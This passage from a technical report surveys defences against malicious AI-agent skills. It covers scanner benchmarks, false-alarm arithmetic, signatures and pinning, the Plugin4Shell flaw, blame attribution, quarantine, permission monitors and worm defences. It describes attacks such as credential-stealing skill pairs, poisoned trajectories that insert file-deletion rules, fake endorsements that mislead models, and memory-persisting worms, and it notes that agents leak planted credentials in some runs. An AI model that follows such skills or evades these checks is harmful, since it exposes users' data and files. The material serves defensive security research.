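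Neither method can determine what an operation is for. A command that deletes a folder looks the same in a clean-up skill as in one that destroys the user's documents. SkillsMetric detected 93% of skills that sent data out, but none of the 11 that deleted files or damaged permissions. It detected 5 of the 12 skills that relied on harmful written instructions, and those 5 also contained code. Overall, it detected 62% of the 266 malicious skills and flagged about 5% of the 2,000 harmless ones. The researchers made the malicious skills themselves, mostly by inserting payloads into real skills.

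Results on real attacks are worse. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on the 157 malicious skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues and on 299 harmless ones. Without a language model, Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 7% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 16%. The low rates are unsurprising, since Liu and colleagues found that most of these skills' vulnerabilities were in the written instructions.

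### Language-model review

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and assess whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. It can therefore flag a spreadsheet skill that uploads workbooks, even if each command is common in other skills.

The largest test is *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Its 3,944 malicious skills include 703 from real attacks and 3,214 that the researchers generated and then ran to confirm that they did harm. Its 4,000 harmless skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

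| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules only | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

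Language models greatly improved detection, but they also flagged many harmless skills that install programs or request access keys. VirusTotal's reported false-alarm rate is probably too low, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

Some scanners had more trouble detecting harmful instructions than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99% of the code attacks but 75% of the instruction attacks. In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them.

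A measured detection rate depends as much on the choice of malicious skills as on the choice of scanner. VirusTotal detected 88% of the 703 skills from real attacks, four times its overall rate. Most of these skills delivered malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9% of those that stole passwords and keys. A test on recent attacks may therefore mainly show how well a scanner detects one campaign.

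Ou and colleagues' scanner, SkillLite, uses a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. Fixed rules first collect suspicious passages. The model then infers what the skill is supposed to do and checks whether the passages fit that purpose. SkillLite detected 74% of the 157 real malicious skills and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard, running on the same small model, detected 87% and flagged 17%. SkillLite took about 19 seconds per skill, so checking 98,380 skills one after another would take about 22 days.

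A language model that reads only a skill's files cannot verify claims about the outside world, such as who owned the web address in the AIR test skill. The files can also influence the model's judgment, for instance by describing a harmful step as routine maintenance.

### Program analysis combined with a language model

Some scanners use program analysis to connect the parts of a skill and a language model to interpret them. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose instructions ask for a diagnostic bundle, whose settings file copies the user's Amazon credentials into the bundle, and whose script uploads it. Each step could appear in a legitimate troubleshooting skill. The paper's scanner, MalSkills, extracts sensitive operations from all three files and links them in a graph, which shows the credentials reaching an outside server.

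In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills detected 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Detection fell to 27% without the method's fixed rules for finding operations, and false alarms rose to 49% without the language model's reasoning about the graph.

In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model mainly to translate written instructions into simple program statements, such as "read this file" and "send the result to this address". Their scanner, SCS, joins these statements to the skill's code and tracks whether each piece of data is trustworthy, whether it is sensitive and what it can be used for. It then applies fixed rules to determine whether the combination is dangerous.

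The paper illustrates the benefit with a presentation skill that has a "backup" step, apparently the clone described by Liu and colleagues. The instructions make the step look routine, and the script looks like an ordinary upload. Two rule-based scanners missed the attack, and three scanners that use language models either missed it or gave different results with different models. SCS detected it with every model tested.

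On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS caught an average of 95% of the malicious ones across five models. It also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. The translation was right for 92.5% to 94.5% of individual instructions. If errors were independent, a skill with ten instructions would be translated without a mistake only about half the time, although many mistakes would not affect the verdict.

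The same paper reports that MalSkills flagged about 60% of harmless skills in a retest, compared with 5% in its developers' own test. The retest used different language models, which probably explains part of the gap. But when Wang and colleagues changed the model in their own test, the false alarm rate never exceeded 24%, so the choice of harmless skills probably mattered too. An operator should measure the false alarm rate on its own library before relying on a published one.

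Neither scanner can analyse a program that an outside address will serve only later.

### Running the skill in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment with fake files and passwords. The scanner runs the skill there, usually through an agent, and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. This can reveal harmful behaviour even if the skill's author has disguised the code.

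A sandbox detects only what a skill does during the test. Some payloads run only during a particular task, on a particular date or on a particular type of computer. Malware may also detect the test environment and stay inactive, or try to break out of it.

Sandbox results also depend on which agent runs the skill. Chen, Ji and colleagues placed a marked credential in a sandbox and ran malicious skills there. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credential in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models ran different sets of skills, and not every skill tried to steal credentials. Even so, a cautious agent can make a malicious skill look harmless in a sandbox, and a less cautious agent may later carry out the attack.

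Guo and colleagues had a similar problem when they built their benchmark. Skills with malicious code showed the intended behaviour in 94.5% of cases, but those with malicious instructions did so in only 75.8%. Some of the skills that didn't show it were presumably failed attacks, while others might have worked with a different agent or task.

Sandbox results can also be hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues could recover only 57 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. When they ran the published version of the same detection system, which includes a sandbox stage, it detected 6 of the 57. They did not explain the failures, which may have occurred because some of the attackers' servers had gone offline.

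### Detecting copies that agents wrote

Scanning skills before they enter a library may not be enough if agents then copy the harmful parts into skills of their own. In *EVOMAL*, Wu and colleagues tried four detectors on the 8 planted skills and on 275 infected skills that agents had written:

| Detector | Planted skills caught | Harmless library skills flagged | Agent-written copies caught | Uninfected agent-written skills flagged |
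|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known malicious names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit, a code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Bandit, after a one-line change to the malicious code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt-Guard, an injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The injection classifier flagged every planted skill, but also nearly half of the harmless ones. On the copies, it flagged uninfected skills about four times as often as infected ones. The code scanner did better, but it relied on one feature of the code, and its detection rate fell sharply when that feature changed.

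Wu and colleagues also tested a filter that rejected suspicious new skills just before the agent stored them. It kept every infected copy out of the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks the agent had already run the harmful code by then. Malicious code with small changes also got past the filter.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, which hides how a scanner would perform in a registry where malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones. It would then produce

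$$0.90 \times 157 \approx 141 \text{ correct flags}$$

$$0.08 \times 98{,}223 \approx 7{,}858 \text{ false flags}$$

Only 141 of about 8,000 flags, or 1.8%, would be correct. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours, and 16 malicious skills would still get through. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%, or one false alarm per 700 harmless skills.

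On MalSkillBench, where half of the skills were malicious, 85% of AI-Infra-Guard's flags were correct. By the same calculation, about 0.9% of its flags would be correct in this registry if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. For SkillLite, the figure would be about 2.4%, based on its results on real malicious skills.

The same scanner is much more useful during an attack wave. In Koi's first audit of ClawHub, 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. If the scanner caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 8% of the rest, about 60% of its flags would have been correct. A registry could therefore justify blocking flagged skills automatically during an attack wave, even if it would normally send them for review.

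Two large scans suggest that false alarms can be less common in practice than in benchmarks. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 public skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. Its false flags were about 0.15% of all skills scanned, compared with 5% in its developers' benchmark. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills, and sandbox tests and manual review confirmed 627 of them. Its unconfirmed flags were 2.8% of all skills scanned, compared with a false-alarm rate of 24% in its benchmark. One possible reason is that many public skills are simple and contain little that a scanner would flag. The researchers reviewed only the flagged skills, so the number of malicious skills each scanner missed is unknown.

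### What a second check changes

A registry can reduce false alarms by acting only when a second check also flags the skill. The table assumes that every check has 90% detection and 8% false alarms:

| Checks that must all flag the skill | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 141 | 7,858 | 1.8% |
| Two, independent | 127 | 629 | 17% |
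| Three, independent | 114 | 50 | 69% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 127 | 3,929 | 3.1% |

A second independent check removes more than 90% of the false alarms but lets another 14 malicious skills through. If both checks make the same mistakes, most of the benefit disappears. This could easily happen with two language models that both flag any skill that installs software.

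Scanners in use today often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared VirusTotal, a set of code rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. Pairs of scanners flagged the same skill 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as they would have by chance. That seems close to the independence assumed in the table, but the table also assumes that both checks can detect the same attacks.

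This second assumption failed badly on ClawHub. The registry's automated review judged 206 of the skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, so requiring both to agree would have caught at most 14. The 206 verdicts are not a reliable count of malicious skills, because they came mostly from a language model that was given the scanners' results. But the gap between the scanners is to be expected, since VirusTotal looks for malware and SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and permissions.

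Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they required Sentry's scanner or AI-Infra-Guard to agree with two tools built for other purposes, the false alarm rate fell below 2%, but the detection rate fell to about 36%. At the share of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be correct. When a flag from any one tool was enough, one combination caught every malicious skill but also flagged 99.6% of the harmless ones.

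A better second check uses different evidence from the first. For example, if a scanner flags a skill for uploading files, a reviewer can check whether the project it belongs to has a reason to do so. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) tested this with an automated review of the surrounding GitHub repository. Of 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious after the review. Two researchers separately examined 18 repositories from the flagged group and judged all of them harmless.

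The review cost about one cent per skill, so checking the 8,000 flags in the example would cost about $80. However, the study had no confirmed malicious skills, so it could not measure how many attacks the review would wrongly clear. It also left out skills hosted on ClawHub, where many of the known attacks took place, because they had no GitHub repository to examine.

An attacker can also supply convincing context. Karli copied Paperclip's entire source code along with its skills, so a review that only checked whether the skills matched their repository would probably have cleared them. Checking who controlled the repository would have been more likely to expose the clone.

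## Auditing contributions and tracing harm to its source

Checking who controls a repository is one part of auditing, and it might have exposed the Paperclip clone. An audit can address three questions: who sent a contribution, whether the version an agent runs is the one somebody reviewed, and whether the contribution caused a given harm or gain. Cryptography can largely answer the first two. The third requires experiments, and the answer can depend on how the investigator divides responsibility.

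### Signatures, hashes, pins and provenance

A content hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and with modern hashing methods nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. A reviewer who approves a spreadsheet skill can publish its hash, and an agent can then calculate the hash of its own copy and check that they match.

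A digital signature ties the file to a key. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Pinning makes an agent keep installing one version, usually identified by a hash, until the operator chooses another.

Build provenance is a record of how a file was made. With in-toto, an open framework for build provenance, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one and which files may pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. If somebody added a line to a skill's script between review and packaging, the script's hash at the start of packaging would not match its hash at the end of review.

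| Method | What a successful check proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed | Who made it |
| Signature | Someone with the private key approved this exact file | Whether a thief has the key, and whether a newer version exists |
| Pinned version | The agent has the version the operator chose | What the skill fetches from elsewhere when it runs |
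| Build provenance | The approved parties made the file from the listed inputs | Whether those inputs were true or safe |

An attacker can exploit these gaps without breaking any cryptography. Badhe and Tiwari describe a version rollback, in which an attacker replaces a repaired skill with an older, vulnerable version whose signature is genuine. A pin would not have protected users of the AIR test skill, because AIR changed a web page, not the skill's files.

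Agents also need software that checks signatures for them, since a model may accept a skill description's claims without verifying them. When Badhe and Tiwari added invented endorsements such as "Official Skill" to malicious skills, a Gemini model choosing among five candidates picked the malicious one for 45.6% of requests. Removing such claims from the model's input cut this to 8.7%.

None of these methods can determine whether a skill is safe. In the same paper, fixed rules that checked signatures, hashes, version numbers, permissions and dangerous commands rejected no harmless skills but admitted 52.9% of malicious ones. Three of the six kinds of attack tested involved tampering with signatures, files or versions, and the other three relied on misleading descriptions, excessive permissions or hidden instructions. A rate near 50% is consistent with the rules catching most of the tampering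 and little else. Adding a language model that compared each skill's description with its behaviour lowered the rate to 7.9%, but the combined check rejected 20% of harmless skills.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin protects users only if the agent checks what it has installed. In September 2026, AIR described a flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. It affected plugins, which are add-ons that can include skills.

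According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a marketplace would review a plugin and pin it to one commit, a saved version of the code in Git. The agent would request that commit from Git and install whatever came back without checking it against the pin. Because Git can interpret such a request in more than one way, whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

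Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that the attacker could be a plugin author who turned malicious, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, or a repository's new owner. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the user did not need to do anything.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit it has and stops unless that commit matches the pin. AIR argues that no marketplace can fully do this for users, because it is the agent that turns the pin into files.

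AIR told all four vendors in June. By late September, their responses differed widely:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on June 16 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the vendors. Claude Code's release notes did not mention the fix, so operators who rely on them to identify urgent updates had no reason to hurry. The Codex changelog did mention a new check on pinned plugins, which independently supports AIR's account. AIR sells protection against such attacks, and the "millions of agents" in its headline refers to agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked.

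Many plugins may not be pinned at all. Red Hat (2026) warned that updates to Claude Code plugins had neither a pinned version nor a content hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin received whatever the repository contained then. This is consistent with AIR's account if only some marketplaces pin plugins. Without a pin, a malicious owner only has to publish new code.

### A genuine signature on a poisoned skill

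Suppose the operator of a SkillClaw library signs every skill its evolver writes and keeps complete provenance records. As in PoisonedEvolution, an attacker supplies three false trajectories out of 30, and the evolver adds a rule to delete source files. The new skill's signature is genuine, its hash matches, and its provenance record correctly shows that the approved evolver made it from those 30 trajectories. Every check passes because nobody altered the skill after the evolver wrote it.

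Signing the trajectories would address the problem more directly. Chen and colleagues made their false records from tasks that an agent had completed, rewriting part of the history but keeping the file names and the result. If the platform recorded each session itself and signed the record before the contributor could change it, the rewritten version would fail the signature check. But this would not stop attacks such as BadEvolve, where the records are genuine.

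Provenance is more useful once somebody has noticed the harm. If the library links each rule to the trajectories that supported it, an investigator who finds the deletion rule can go straight to the three records and the accounts behind them instead of searching the whole pool. The diversity gate needs the same links to count independent supporters before promotion.

### Treating every update as a new skill

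Updates need their own check because a skill normally keeps its users' trust when its contents change. In July 2026, Badhe and Tiwari tested a library that sends every update through admission again. The library verifies the publisher, restricts which software packages the skill may import, and compares embeddings of the old and new instructions, flagging the update if they differ too much.

This check caught 92.5% of malicious updates. It also flagged 37% of harmless ones, mostly because they substantially reorganised the instructions. The baseline was a library that accepts every update unchecked, so the results don't establish whether this check beats a simpler one, such as having someone read the changed lines.

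The false alarms would be manageable in a small library. A company that receives 20 updates a month would have to review about seven harmless ones. In a registry with 1,000 updates, five of them malicious, the check would catch four or five of the malicious updates but also flag about 368 harmless ones, so only about 1.2% of its flags would be correct.

The method missed some harmful instructions because they changed the text too little to exceed its limit. A few added lines can do serious damage, as in the cloned presentation skill. A check on large changes therefore works best alongside a scan of every new line for dangerous actions. Operators should also compare each update with the last version that a person reviewed, since small changes can add up over several releases.

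Badhe and Tiwari don't state how many updates they tested, so the precision of the percentages is unknown. They created the malicious updates themselves and did not follow skills over a long period, when trust in a maintainer would be most likely to become outdated.

### From a harmful result back to a contributor

A session log can show that an agent loaded a skill before doing harm, but not that the skill caused the harm. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, models ran a downloaded script less often with a risky pair of skills than with no skills. An investigator who saw only the logs from the pair might well have blamed the pair for the script runs.

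Federated learning has a method of working backwards from a bad result. Suppose a model labels a green car as a bird. The server can estimate how far each client's updates pushed the model towards that answer:

$$I_k = -\sum_t \frac{n_k}{n}\, \nabla \ell(w_t) \cdot u_k^t$$

Here $u_k^t$ is the change that client *k* sent in round *t*, and $n_k/n$ is the client's weight in the average. The loss *ℓ* is low when the model calls the car a bird, and its gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter. A positive total means the client moved the model towards the wrong answer. If the gradient is (−2, 1) and two clients each have weight 1/2, a client that sends (3, 0) scores 3 and one that sends (0, 1) scores −0.5.

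The score is approximate and works best when each update is small. A high score is only grounds for suspicion, because an honest client with many photographs of green birds might also score high. The server must also keep every client's updates, which federated learning does not otherwise require.

A skill written in text has no such gradient, but an investigator can test its effect more directly by rerunning the agent without it. This works well when one skill is responsible, but when two or more are, the result of removing one depends on which other skills are present.

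### Dividing the blame between two skills

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint result among those who contributed to it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and researchers in federated learning use it to value clients, for example to decide how much each should earn. It adds the contributors one at a time and notes how much the result changes when each arrives. It then averages those changes over every possible order:

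$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all contributors, *S* is a group that does not include contributor *i*, and *v(S)* is the result when only that group contributes. In federated learning, *v* is usually the accuracy of a model built from the group's updates. For a skill library, *v* could be the amount of harm.

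The backup skill and the debugging skill together publish a user's credentials, but neither causes harm alone, so *v* is 0 for each of them and 1 for the pair. Whichever skill is added second gets all the blame, because the harm appears only then. Averaging over the two orders gives each skill half the blame.

When two skills cause harm only in combination, removing a skill and adding one give different results as tests of blame. Removing either skill prevents all the harm, so a removal test assigns each skill a full share, and the shares add up to twice the actual harm. Adding either skill to an agent that has neither causes no harm, so an addition test assigns no share to either.

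The pattern reverses if an attacker has published two copies of one malicious skill, and either copy is enough to do the damage:

| Method | Harm requires both skills | Either copy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Add one skill to an agent with neither | 0 | 1 |
| Remove one skill from an agent with both | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

A registry that relied on removal tests would conclude that neither of the two copies mattered. The Shapley value avoids this mistake, but it is the same in both cases, even though removing one skill solves the problem only in the first. An operator deciding what to remove should therefore look at the individual tests as well as the average.

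An equal split also doesn't mean equal fault, because the Shapley value doesn't account for intent or for carelessness such as the debugging skill's unchecked uploads.

Copying also causes a problem if a library uses the value to reward contributors. Suppose an honest author's skill is the only one that can repair old workbooks, so it earns all the credit for those repairs. If someone publishes nine exact copies, each of the ten skills gets a tenth of the credit, and the copier collects 90%. A library can prevent this by using signed and dated records to identify the original and giving the copies no separate share.

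### Tracing a rule to its evidence

The same reasoning applies to the records behind an evolved skill. An operator could delete a suspicious trajectory, run the evolver again and see whether the harmful rule disappears. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this would often fail. Two false records among 30 worked nearly as often as three, so deleting one of the three would lower the attack's success rate by only 16 percentage points.

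The first false record added 20 points to the success rate, the second 64 and the third 16, assuming a rate of zero with no false records. Because the three records were interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of about 33 points. An investigator can avoid much of this arithmetic by deleting all the records from one account or group of related accounts at once.

### What the tests cost

An exact Shapley calculation for an agent with 30 skills would require a result for each of more than a billion subsets. Sampling 200 random orders instead would require about 6,000 test configurations. In the credentials example, where the exact value for each of the two skills is one half, the estimates would typically be off by about 0.035. These figures assume the harm occurs every time both skills are present, which is optimistic for an agent that may behave differently from one run to the next.

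Even a simple test comparing runs with and without one skill can also take many runs. If a skill causes an obvious harm in 2.5% of tasks, a tester needs 119 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 598 if the harm occurs in 0.5% of tasks. Reliably detecting a subtler effect, such as a fall in the success rate from 80% to 78%, would take about 6,500 tasks with the skill and as many without it.

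The tester should keep the model, the tasks and the other installed skills the same in both sets of runs. The tester can use logs to choose the tasks. If three users lost rows from payroll workbooks, testing on copies of payroll workbooks is likely to reveal the cause much sooner than testing on a random sample of tasks.

### When privacy hides the evidence

All of this requires access to individual contributions, which many federated systems try to prevent. An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so these systems use secure aggregation, which gives the server only the total of the updates.

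Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 10. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 25 for B and C, the clients send:

$$2+40+7=49 \qquad 3-40+25=-12 \qquad 10-7-25=-22$$

The total is 15, the same as 2 + 3 + 10, because the random numbers cancel. But the server cannot determine that C sent 10, so it cannot directly clip C's update, compare its direction with the others or trace a later error to it.

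Secure aggregation is hard to apply to skill patches because a language model has to read the patches to merge them. Systems such as FederatedSkill withhold the trajectories instead, so a reviewer can judge whether a patch looks sensible but not whether the evidence behind it is real.

As a compromise, the client can send a hash of each trajectory with the patch and keep the trajectory itself. If an independent auditor later asks for the trajectory, the client can't substitute a different one because its hash wouldn't match. The original could still be false, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as logs from the tools the agent used. Random audits also catch little unless they cover a large share of trajectories. If an attacker needs three false trajectories and the auditor examines 5% of all trajectories, the chance of examining at least one of the three is about 14%. If the auditor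 examines 20%, the chance is about 49%. It would make sense to examine all the evidence for patches that delete files, install software or contact new servers, and a sample of the evidence for other patches.

The server could also test the patch on invented data. A client that has learned how to repair a payroll workbook could submit a small workbook that has the same fault but uses made-up names and figures. The server would then run an agent on it with and without the patch. This test reveals no real salaries and does not depend on the client's claims about its own results. But the client still chooses the example, so the server should add test workbooks of its own.

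Systems that need secure aggregation can apply it to small groups. Suppose 100 clients form ten random groups of ten each round, and the server sees only each group's total. If one persistent attacker's update is large enough to make its group's total stand out, the server has ten suspects after the first round. A given honest client lands in the attacker's group with a probability of 1 in 11. After three rounds with new groups each time, the expected number of honest clients that were in the suspicious group every time is

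$$99 \times \left(\frac{1}{11}\right)^3 \approx 0.07$$

Regrouping clients would usually leave the attacker as the only suspect, but it could also let the server learn more about honest clients, particularly those whose updates change little from round to round. A system could limit this by regrouping only when it has a specific harm to investigate.

Contributors' identities can stay private in a similar way. An outside organisation could verify each person, issue them a single pseudonym, and reveal their name only after an investigation confirms harm. The library could then count independent contributors and ban a malicious one without knowing who the others are.

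## Quarantine, limited permissions and recall

Some bad skills will get past every check, so an operator also has to limit what those skills can do inside the library. In the model Wu and colleagues use, a bad skill spreads faster when agents copy it more often, tasks retrieve it more often, and its copies survive longer. Total harm also depends on the damage an agent does each time it follows the skill. A warning to agents reduces copying, quarantine reduces retrieval, recall reduces survival, and limited permissions reduce the damage per use.

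### A warning against copying

The easiest measure is what Wu and colleagues call the counter-prompt, a few lines of text that an operator adds to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. It warns the agent that code in retrieved skills may be presented as mandatory, which can be a sign of tampering, and tells the agent to write only the code its task needs.

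With the warning, the six models produced infected skills in at most 1.8% of tasks in the main tests, and none of the copies contacted the stand-in server. The rate stayed at or below 2.6% with other payloads, with planted skills aimed at one kind of task, and after five rounds of copying. The one exception, the 6.7% in the paper's abstract, was one infected skill in a group of 15 tasks.

The instruction not to copy accounts for most of the warning's effect. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V4-Pro only to be careful, it still made infected skills in about 30% of tasks, compared with 0.7% under the full warning. The full warning also worked against several rewritten versions of the attack, but the researchers did not test an attacker who had read the warning and tailored the attack to it. The warning also reduced how much harmless code the agents copied, but no model completed significantly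 fewer tasks as a result.

The warning works only if the model obeys it, and it protects a shared library only if enough operators use it. In the earlier example of a skill for opening workbooks, each infected skill led to 1.5 new ones per round. For the infection to die out, the share of agents that have the warning and always obey it must exceed

$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho} = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 33\%$$

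With a reproduction number of 3, more than 67% of agents would need the warning for the infection to die out. This assumes that agents with and without the warning retrieve infected skills equally often. The warning also doesn't protect an agent that runs the attacker's skill directly instead of copying from it.

### Signed quarantine

Wu and colleagues also propose a library with two levels. Agents can retrieve skills only from the first level, where every skill has a curator's signature and an entry in a log that only the curator can extend. Skills that agents write go into the second level, the quarantine, which the library's search excludes. A new infected skill therefore has a retrieval rate of zero, however readily a model copies.

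The paper proves that an agent's chance of retrieving an infected skill from quarantine is negligible, because an attacker would have to forge the curator's signature. The proof applies to every model and every version of the attack, but it depends on some conditions:

- Agents cannot get hold of the curator's key or induce the curator to sign their skills.
- No agent-written skill leaves quarantine during the period in question.
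- The text of a quarantined skill cannot reach a model by another route, such as an error log or a summary of past work.

The theorem rules out onward spread but not the first infection. If a curator approves a planted skill by mistake, agents will keep retrieving it and copying from it. While the planted skills stayed in the library, quarantine would presumably have held Qwen3-Coder-Next's infection rate near its initial 34.6%, not reduced it to zero. Agents would also still have run their new skills before storing them, so the payload could have done damage on those users' machines.

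A library that never approves quarantined skills cannot gain new skills from its agents. Once a curator starts approving them, quarantine no longer guarantees containment, and the outcome depends on how many infected skills the curator misses. The curator doesn't have to be very accurate to stop the spread. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the curator misses 40% of infected skills, the number falls to 0.6, below the 1 needed to sustain the spread. But the curator's mistakes may be related. A curator who takes the harmful code for a standard part of one skill will probably do the same with its descendants, so the miss rate for that infection could be close to 100%.

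The paper does not measure how much curator time review would take. In its experiment, agents wrote a skill for each of 153 tasks, so reviewing one round at ten minutes per skill would take more than 25 hours. An operator could save much of this time by reviewing skills in order of expected use. If a skill would save ten minutes in each of 30 tasks a day, each day in quarantine adds five hours of work, so it deserves a prompt review. A skill for one unusual workbook may never be worth reviewing, because other agents lose little if it stays in quarantine.

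How much the delay slows learning depends on how good the unreviewed skills are. On SkillsBench, self-written skills made agents slightly worse, while Jiang and colleagues note that curated skills could let a smaller model outperform a larger one without skills. Those results suggest that agents lose little by waiting for a curator. But the clients in FederatedSkill gained several percentage points from patches that no person had reviewed, and a quarantine would have delayed those gains.

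### Permissions and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its task requires. A skill that recalculates workbooks needs to read and write files in one folder, but it doesn't need the network. Without network access, a poisoned version can't upload the workbook, even if every scanner missed the payload.

A sandbox can enforce such limits in everyday work as well as in tests. It could also prevent some harmful combinations of skills. If the backup skill and the debugging skill ran in separate sandboxes with no shared folder, the debugging skill would have no credentials to upload. The software for this is becoming easier to obtain. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added OpenSandbox, a platform from Alibaba for running agents and their code in isolation, to the open standards and software it hosts for agents.

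Badhe and Tiwari tested a monitor that checks permissions before each tool call. It also labels sensitive data and tracks the labels from one tool to the next, so it can block transfers to untrusted destinations. In the test, the monitor reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 23%. The monitor failed when the model summarised or rephrased the sensitive data, because the new text no longer matched the labelled text. A complete ban on network access would avoid this weakness because it doesn't depend on recognising the data. Many useful skills need the network, however, so an operator may have to allow a short list of addresses instead.

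Partial limits can leave one half of an attack working. Zha and Wang tried their worm with different permissions on one agent framework:

| What the agent may do | Infection persists | Infection spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Only the last setting stopped both, but it also stopped the agent's normal work. Ordinary permissions cannot distinguish a message the user wanted from one an attacker wanted.

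CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but cannot use any tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each action. A malicious web page can therefore supply a false value but cannot add a step to the program.

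Skills don't fit this division well because their purpose is to tell the agent what to do. If the agent trusts a skill, a poisoned one can influence the program, but if it treats the skill as data, it cannot follow the skill's procedure. The design should therefore work best when an honest skill reads hostile content. It could also have stopped the AIR test skill's documentation page from giving the agent new commands, but it would have blocked genuine installation instructions on that page too. The policy checks still help when a trusted skill is malicious, since they can block the program from sending a workbook to an outsider.

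### Theft and corrupted advice

Permissions stop theft more easily than they stop bad advice because theft requires sending data or money somewhere. The task does not require this, so an operator can forbid it. Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill that had agents pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet so that the publisher could buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any. A spending limit, or a rule that the user must approve each payment, would have capped the loss.

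The skill that recommended financial products for commission was different because it did harm through the advice it was meant to give. Blocking its publisher's website would have stopped it from fetching new links, but the publisher could have written the same links into the skill. The three skills that hid a drug interaction from a doctor needed no unusual access either. To limit this kind of harm, someone has to check the advice itself, for instance by comparing a recommendation with an independent source before acting on it.

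Limited permissions cannot prevent all damage to files. A spreadsheet skill, for example, needs permission to edit rows, so the operator cannot forbid it to delete any. But if the agent always works on a copy and keeps the original for a few months, the user can recover deleted rows after noticing that they are missing. This helps with both poisoned and unsafe skills.

### Keeping harmful text from coming back

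Zha and Wang also designed a defence, RTW-A, against infections that survive in an agent's files. Suppose a message persuades an agent to add a line to its to-do list. An hour later the agent wakes up, reads the list and forwards the line to other agents. The agent has permission for each step, so the defence looks for the dangerous sequence: outside text enters a file, a model reads that file later, and the model then does something risky. It interrupts the sequence in four ways:

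- Agents cannot change the files that define their identity and basic rules. Only a signed update from an administrator can.
- The agent's software labels a file as tainted if outside text may have influenced it. A model with high-risk permissions cannot read a tainted file.
- New entries in long-term memory have to fit fixed fields, which leave no room for commands or instructions for future sessions. The software decides what to accept.
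- After reading outside content that it cannot avoid, such as an email, a model loses its high-risk permissions until it starts again with an empty context.

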